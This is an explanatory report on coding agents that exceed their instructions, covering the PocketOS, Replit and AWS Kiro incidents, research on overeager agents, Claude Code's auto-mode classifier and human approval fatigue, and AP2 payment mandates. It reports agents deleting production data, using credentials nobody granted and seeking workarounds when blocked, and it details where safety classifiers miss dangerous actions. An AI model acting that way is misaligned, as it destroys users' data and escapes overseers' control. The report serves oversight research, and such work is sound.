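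Crane also wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not work, because an agent can do that as easily as a person can. A text message or email works if the agent can't read it. Railway's system, which could tell what the volume was, would have to write the message, because the agent's description might repeat its mistake. If Crane had been asked whether the agent could delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed.

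### Who was to blame

Crane mostly criticizes Railway. He objects to the instant deletion, the backups on the same volume and the unrestricted tokens, and complains that Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service at the same time. Abdelwahab accepts some of this but stresses that the agent used an old API route, bypassing protections Railway had built. Railway's MCP server for agents offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no long-lived token on the customer's machine. Crane argues that this server relies on the same weak permissions. The agent never used the server, so the incident doesn't show whether he is right.

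Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. His post doesn't establish whether those guardrails were running and failed to stop the command, or weren't running. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. The model made a bad decision when it deleted storage it hadn't identified, using a credential nobody had given it for the task. Responsibility was clearer in Lemkin's case because one company supplied both the agent and the database, and Masad accepted the fault.

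Others blamed the customers. A participant in the forum thread wrote that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine". The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production. That fits Lemkin's project better than Crane's, because PocketOS had assigned the agent to staging and did not know what the token could do. The Stack faulted Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. SaaStr concedes it never considered that one database might serve both purposes.

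Crane should not have left a powerful token where an agent could read it. But developers often leave tokens in files, and a host can't rely on all its customers to stop. Railway's API change protected every customer, including careless ones, whichever model or coding tool they use. So the host's failure seems the most important one in the PocketOS case, even though the model made the first mistake.

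### How often coding agents exceed their instructions

Two incidents reported by the victims aren't enough to estimate how often such failures occur. People post about a deleted database but not about the many sessions in which an agent followed the rules, and companies that lose data without disclosing it don't appear in the record. For the same reason, the cases don't establish that written instructions are useless or that Replit and Cursor are more dangerous than their competitors. The problem also occurs outside customers' projects, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that models in internal tests had left their permitted environment.

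Researchers began to measure this behaviour in 2026. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave harmless tasks to four coding products running six models, in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some trash, some project files and the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords, whereas an agent that respects the request would remove the trash and ask about the rest.

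The researchers call an action overeager if the request did not authorize it and it either changed something or read something sensitive. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or by implication, $W(a)$ whatever action $a$ changes, $R(a)$ whatever it reads, and $S$ a list of sensitive places. Then $a$ is overeager if

$$a \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl(W(a) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ R(a) \cap S \neq \varnothing\bigr)$$

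On average, 10.8 percent of runs contained at least one such action, but the rate ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 percent depending on the product and model. The product made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but in only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, so asking first didn't obviously make it less useful.

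These rates are imperfect estimates of everyday risk. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt agents and did not test the automated reviewers that some products use to check commands. They used fixed rules to flag overeager runs, and when a person reviewed a sample of 50, about a quarter of the flagged runs were acceptable, all from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do. In 76 paired scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 3.9 percent of runs with the statement and 15.8 percent without it. The benefit may be smaller in general, because it was only 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios tested with another model. Independent confirmation was scarce at first, and a July 2026 survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI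 Coding Agents*, listed only this paper on the subject.

Lim and Neo (2026) later ran a more realistic test with three newer models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They had the models continue real coding sessions in situations that invited overreach. Most runs stayed within the user's request, but the rate depended heavily on the situation. For example, the models seldom used a colleague's login, but they usually overrode the protection on a read-only file when it blocked the task. After a written project rule against overriding the protection was added, two of the models stopped doing it entirely and the third sometimes continued.

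Neither test measures how often real users suffer damage. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which examined records of 20,574 real sessions. They used an AI model to help find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38 percent of these episodes and gone beyond the request in 10 percent of them. In about nine in ten episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust. Eleven episodes, or 0.07 percent, caused damage that was hard to reverse, roughly one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of the eleven, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, such as by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work.

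The true rate could be higher or lower. The records come from developers who chose to make their sessions public, so they leave out private projects and most work inside companies, where a deleted database would do the most harm. The count also leaves out damage that nobody mentioned in the conversation. The model that rated each episode's severity agreed with human experts only 64 percent of the time, so a count as small as eleven is uncertain.

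Tang and colleagues also caution that the low figure does not prove the agents are safe. In cases where the records show how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3 percent and after the developer objected in 91 percent. Developers who watch each step can often object before a mistake spreads. Crane could not, because the deletion was over in nine seconds.

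## Amazon's outages and the second human approver

Lemkin and Crane depended on outside companies for most of their safeguards. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, runs its own safeguards and normally requires a second person to approve changes to production. One of its services still went down in December 2025 after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it.

### The December 2025 interruption

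The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro was making changes in mid-December when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of resources on which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's report.

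The failure affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. In a reply published in February 2026, Amazon stressed that its computing, storage and database services kept working and that no customer had asked about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson called the event brief, but neither Amazon's reply nor the spokesperson specified how long it lasted.

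According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers could also make the change without the usual second approval. Employees described another outage, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool, and a senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was false, and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

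### Why both explanations can be true

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and Amazon argues the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called AI's involvement a coincidence.

The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to carry it out. With a correct role, AWS's systems would presumably have rejected the command. If Kiro had chosen a different repair, the extra permissions might have gone unnoticed. Because Kiro had the engineer's full authority, one mistake in setting it up was enough to cause an outage. An engineer can hold an unnecessary permission for years without using it, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may use any permission it has, as the PocketOS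 agent did with its token.

Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo agrees but points out that an agent made this one. That leaves open how often agents make such mistakes, and later remarks by Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, make the word "coincidence" harder to accept. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Brandwine describes agents that become fixated on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it, with no attacker involved. Telling such an agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do it. Explaining that the action would disrupt production works much better. Brandwine was describing agents in general, but the pattern closely resembles the December incident.

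Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. According to an excerpt from The Register in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, the company provided no data that would let outsiders check this claim.

By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. Since employees said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", someone may have changed that setting or approved a broad set of actions in advance. Even with the default setting, the request goes to the engineer who assigned the task, who may share the agent's mistaken view of the problem. Huang argues that Amazon's engineers authorized the tool to help with coding, but nobody authorized it to judge that deleting a production environment was the right fix. A second approver could have separately considered whether to delete the environment.

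### Amazon's remedies

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December incident, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder also lists staff training. But Amazon doesn't specify what the peer approves, and The Stack asked whether the rule concerns an agent's access. If a colleague approves only an engineer's access for an afternoon, an agent using that access can still delete anything the role allows, whereas requiring approval for the deletion itself would prevent the agent from deleting on the first engineer's authority alone.

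Brandwine described further controls that directly address inherited permissions. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, who remains responsible for the result. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of privileges, which another policy narrows to fit the task. Brandwine didn't present any of these controls as foolproof, but a separate identity lets Amazon give an agent less authority than its operator, so an error in the operator's role doesn't necessarily carry over to the agent's.

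AWS had recommended much of this before it had coding agents. In comments to NIST, Amazon Web Services (2021) advised government agencies to continuously compare the privileges they had granted with those in use and remove unnecessary ones. It also advised them to minimize people's direct access to systems and to control emergency access at least as strictly as ordinary access. The December incident suggests that AWS did not fully follow its own advice.

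### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One, on 5 March, lasted six hours and prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. An early version of the document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. That reference was removed before the meeting.

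Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. The distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice, which the newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked, matters when designing an approval rule. If Amazon's account is right, a rule requiring extra review only for AI-written code would have missed this incident. A second reviewer might have caught the error by knowing the system, but not by consulting the same wiki.

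The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of retail technology, reportedly wrote that the meeting would in part introduce this requirement. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell's message and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if he proposed the rule and the company did not adopt it.

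Other reports, also based on internal documents, describe a broader measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Amazon's denial concerned only rules for engineers using AI, so it would be consistent with the reset if the reset applied to all changes on those systems.

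A rule based on the importance of the system is also easier to enforce than one based on AI use, because software can determine which system a change affects but may have to rely on the author to disclose that AI helped. A rule for AI-assisted changes may also soon cover almost every change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro.

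### How two-person approval works

AWS's 2021 comments include an article by Clare Liguori, an Amazon developer, on how a code change reaches production. A member of the team responsible for the service must approve the change before it enters the main version of the code. An automated pipeline then tests and releases the change, and it blocks any change that nobody has reviewed.

No engineer has to approve the change after this review, so the reviewer has to consider its release as well as its correctness. Liguori's sample checklist asks whether the author has written new tests, whether existing monitoring covers the change, and whether the team can roll it back without problems. For instance, if the new version will write data in a format the old version can't read, rolling back could cause a second failure, so the reviewer should ask for a different design.

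SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for software supply chains, sets conditions for two-party review. Two trusted people must agree to each change, either the person who submits it and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Reviewers must also review any edits made during the review. An approval applies only in its original context, so approving code for an experimental version doesn't approve it for the main one. The system must clearly show reviewers what would result from accepting the change.

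SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so the number of approvals an AI agent's code needs depends on who submits it. If the agent submits the code under its own identity, two engineers have to approve it. If an engineer submits it under their own name, one colleague's approval is enough, even if the engineer has barely read the code. Requiring two approvals in both cases is safer, because the rule is meant to have two people judge the change.

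SLSA does let an organization exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that copies code from one repository to another. The definition requires that no one acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this definition poorly because one engineer, or a stranger using prompt injection, can direct what it writes even if neither can alter its software.

Code review might not have prevented the December deletion, because an agent with direct access can delete an environment without changing any source code. Using pipelines, as AWS advises, solves this problem if the agent has no other way to change production. Kiro would then have had to propose an edit to the files that define the environment, and a reviewer would have seen the deletion before it took effect.

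### Staged release and automatic rollback

After approval, the pipeline tests the change in several copies of the service. The last copy resembles production as closely as possible and has the same alarms. At one stage, the pipeline installs the new version on the smallest possible part of the service, such as a single virtual machine, to test whether it can work alongside the current version running on the rest.

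The pipeline then releases the change to customers in waves. Graphite, quoting AWS's article, gives typical minimum waits of one hour after each single-machine stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. The pipeline may also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind, because a fault could go unnoticed when few people are using the service. If the change causes problems in production, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version.

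In its guidance on implementing changes, AWS says a team can install new code with its feature switched off, turn the feature on later, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. AWS says it also avoids changing more than one availability zone in a region at the same time, so that a bad change doesn't affect every zone.

These measures limit the damage from a mistake that both the author and the reviewer have missed. They work best for ordinary code, because the previous version still exists and the pipeline can reinstall it. If an agent deletes an environment, engineers may have no intact version to restore and have to rebuild it. Deletions therefore need prior approval more than most code changes do.

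### The cost of reviewing more changes

The waiting time is easier to estimate. If a service is released in four regional waves, the typical minimum waits are 12 hours after the first wave and two hours after each of the next two. That adds up to 16 hours before the last wave can begin, plus the time for the single-machine stages. These waits delay every improvement, including urgent repairs, but nobody has to watch during them, and a pipeline can handle more changes if Amazon adds computing capacity.

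Reviewer time is harder to expand. If a team of eight engineers makes 40 changes a week and each review takes half an hour, each engineer spends 2.5 hours a week reviewing every change once. If agents raise the number of changes to 200, each engineer spends 12.5 hours, or 25 if every change needs a second reviewer. The team must then slow down, hire reviewers or read less carefully.

Amazon was cutting staff while its agents were producing more code. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports more than 30,000 layoffs since October 2025 and quotes a longstanding employee who found the growing workload "untenable". In Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, engineers attribute an increase in urgent incidents to the layoffs, but Amazon disputes the connection. Mandatory review under these conditions could add to the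 workload of the senior staff best able to spot a bad change.

One alternative is for people to review a written specification of what the software must do, and for automated tests to check the code against it. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, argued for this on SE Radio (2026). He said that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to requirements, design, testing and validation, and that a specification can guide both the agent and the tests, with less need to read every line. This could save a great deal of reviewer time on ordinary code. It would help less when an agent is repairing a live system, unless the specification also lists the resources the agent must preserve.

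Amazon has since revised its guidelines for evaluating engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. Engineers therefore have less reason to hand a task to an agent just to meet a target, but the revision doesn't reduce the number of changes that need review.

### Whether the second approver reduces failures

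Amazon has published no figures showing that peer review or the 90-day reset reduced outages. Liguori describes how the pipeline catches faults but doesn't compare failure rates with and without a second reviewer. The argument that a second approver might have prevented the December incident is therefore mostly an inference from the reported facts. The usual approval was absent, and a colleague shown a plan to delete a live environment would have had a good chance of objecting.

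Mature controls don't prevent every failure. A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software. The six-hour retail outage in March followed a software deployment, according to PC Gamer. Neither outage shows that review is useless, since nobody counts the faults that reviewers stopped.

The reset covered a known set of systems for a fixed period, so Amazon could use it to measure the effect. It could compare the share of changes that caused incidents on those systems before, during and after the 90 days. It would have to adjust for the number and size of the changes, because a team that releases less will usually break less, regardless of how good its reviewers are.

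## Claude Code: human approval compared with an automated check

Amazon hasn't shown how many failures its second approver prevents, but Anthropic has compared human approval with an automated check in Claude Code, its coding agent, where the approver is usually the developer who set the task. In a test reported in August 2026, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The result matters beyond Claude Code because official advice to have people approve risky actions relies on them recognizing which actions are risky. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the participants were paid testers with nothing at stake.

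### From constant prompts to an automated check

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, so a developer couldn't start a long task and walk away. One alternative was a sandbox, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine but needs more configuration for each new capability. Another was the --dangerously-skip-permissions setting, which turns the prompts off.

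Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned the approval prompts off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval by the user had played a part in 80 of them.

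In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It began as a research preview on the Team plan and reached the cheaper Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *What's new*. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, although users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, as did developers who used Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic wanted to give these customers' administrators time to review the change.

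According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions still start with manual approval.

### What the check receives and what it blocks

Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit most files in its project folder without review by the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The developer can inspect those edits later through version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and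 makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or tool output, where an attacker could hide instructions. This partly answers AWS's objection to a reviewer that reads the same untrusted text as the agent. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier judges the upload, which the user didn't request, without reading the file. However, the classifier also has less information about the task. If the agent cancels a job by number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

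Anthropic sorts the actions it blocks into four groups:

- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- crossing trust boundaries, such as searching for credentials or running code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work, such as deploying to production

The current rules also cover deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, although PocketOS was using Cursor.

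A user can clear many of these blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission must name the specific danger. "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Users can also add prohibitions such as "don't push", but the classifier rereads them from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces in every mode and which Lemkin's code freeze at Replit lacked.

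When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software prompts the user for approval again. A few deletions, such as erasing the user's whole home directory, bring up a prompt in the terminal even in auto mode. If nobody answers within two minutes, the software blocks the command.

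### The test with 1,053 paid testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

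| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the row and column totals for blocked commands and the two counts where the person and the check disagreed. The remaining numbers can be found by subtraction. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent) and let 110 through. The check would have stopped 937 of those 943, and the person would have added six.

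People stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Testers who click quickly probably get through more prompts, so the rate may also have fallen because a larger share of the late results came from people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

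The testers were not protecting their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer with a live customer database has more reason to read a command. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of what owners would catch on their own systems.

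Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous, so the manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto, a software company, who switches to manual approval for production infrastructure.

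Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. This adds little evidence that the check itself works, because even with auto mode off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models.

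### How uncertain the March figures are

Anthropic had published smaller tests when it launched auto mode in March. The check's false-alarm rate was 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

The first stage alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the 52 actions, but it gave false alarms on 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. The second stage removes most of those false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through.

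Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", but it comes from a small sample. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. A standard 95 percent interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate $\hat p = 9/52$, the sample size $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.094 \text{ to } 0.297$$

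The true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. That range assumes a random sample, but the 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push.

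Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently with 128 ambiguous prompts they wrote for four types of operations work. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent could touch, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The researchers checked 253 actions that changed something against the correct decision for each. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped (95 percent interval, 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

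The 81 percent is consistent with Anthropic's 17 percent, as Ji and colleagues point out. They made every task ambiguous on purpose, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from employees' ordinary work, so the 81 percent doesn't estimate how often the check fails in daily use. It also applies to an early version of auto mode, since the researchers submitted their paper within two weeks of its launch.

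The result limits what can be concluded from the August study. A clearly dangerous command that appears without any lead-up is unlikely to resemble anything the user asked for, so it is easier for the check to catch. Ambiguous requests are harder, and developers have an advantage with them because they know what they meant by "clean up". Neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues gave the same ambiguous actions to developers, so there is no comparison for the cases where human approval might do best.

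### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose that a share $d$ of requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer blocks a share $c$ of the dangerous ones and a share $f$ of the safe ones. The reviewer then approves

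$$1 - cd - f(1 - d)$$

of all requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent and someone who never reads anything approves 100 percent. Auto mode itself, with its 0.4 percent false-alarm rate, lets through 99.6 percent of ordinary calls, and nobody would call it careless on that evidence.

New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Records of Claude Code sessions show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have switched from judging each step to watching the overall direction, which is a reasonable way to supervise a long task if they are still at the screen.

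Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said the same. Reviewing the code may not catch such an action, as with Amazon's December deletion.

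Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't appear to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of one, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't establish the cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

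### Prompts that people can't judge

Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command removes. The approval prompt looks the same in a project where it deletes only the build files as in one where it deletes the source code and its history.

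The researchers address this by running the command first in an isolated copy of the workspace, recording what it changes and showing that record to an AI reviewer, which keeps or discards the result. In tests on tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of tasks, compared with at least 35.3 percent under six existing approval systems. The method can't undo anything that has left the copy, so the researchers cut off outside network access. A person deciding whether to allow a deletion could also use the record.

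Software designers have long known about weak prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2012 showing that few people read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs because they looked like familiar boilerplate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, finds that most coding agents still use the least informative format, a raw command on a single line. Previews of file changes and plans give the most information.

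Clearer prompts may improve people's judgment considerably. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Each prompt explained the action in plain language, with the recipient or amount where relevant. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

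The wording can't explain the whole difference. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The actions were also very different. Only 21 percent of the people who decided on every action let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88 percent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them probably thought the call was helpful, even though nobody had asked for it.

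Fewer prompts didn't improve detection in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participants, who blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. The standing approvals that AWS permits have a related problem, because people may put off the decision that would spare them later prompts.

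Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to matter, but a coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond some point, asking a person to approve more actions makes the system less safe. For example, suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, five of them dangerous. A filter sends 20 actions to a reviewer, including four of the dangerous ones. The reviewer has time to read them and stops two of the four. If the reviewer instead sees all 500 and stops 5 percent of the dangerous ones, the rate in Anthropic's long sessions, the expected number stopped is 0.25. The other numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on the filter, because the reviewer can't stop dangerous actions that the filter misses.

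### When approval by a person is worth having

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the work starts, when changing course is easy. Developers also know what they wanted, so they can judge a plan without working out what a shell command does.

The higher rejection rate shows that people pay attention to plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. A developer rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", and may do so because the agent picked the wrong library or proposed too much work. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether people catch a dangerous step hidden in a plan. A good plan can also lead to a bad command, so each action needs its own check after the developer approves the plan.

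Approval by a person is most likely to work when requests are rare, the reviewer can understand the consequences, and a mistake would be serious enough to justify stopping. Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the August results. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before it sends them.

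However, high stakes alone don't make people careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. If they face the same stream of one-line prompts as everyone else, they may not read them any differently just because the system is safety-critical. A company that wants a person to think before approving the deletion of a production database should let automated checks handle routine requests and make the remaining prompt name the database, its environment and its latest backup.

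## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed proof of what a user allowed

A developer who approves a command in Claude Code is usually at the screen and knows the project, but a shopper may want an agent to buy something hours later, from a shop that has never dealt with either of them. The shop has to confirm that the agent is allowed to buy the item, and whoever holds the shopper's card details has to confirm that it is allowed to pay the amount. Ordinary online checkout doesn't help much, because it is designed for a person clicking "buy".

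Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for payments made by AI agents, in September 2025. The user signs a record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy or pay, and the other parties verify it before they act. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. The same month, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for sign-in standards, announced it would build on AP2 and a related scheme from Mastercard.

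There is little experience with AP2 in real use so far. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. Most of the evidence about AP2 therefore comes from its specification, its published code and simulations.

### Two mandates, each in two forms

AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a text, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

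AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits before anyone knows the final purchase, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase.

Articles from the protocol's launch use older names for the mandates. Dock's *How AP2 Defines What an AI Agent Can Do* explains the "cart mandate" as permission to buy an exact item at an exact price, and the "intent mandate" as permission to find something within limits. The cart mandate is roughly today's closed checkout mandate, and the intent mandate has become the open mandates. The payment mandate kept its name but now also comes in open and closed forms.

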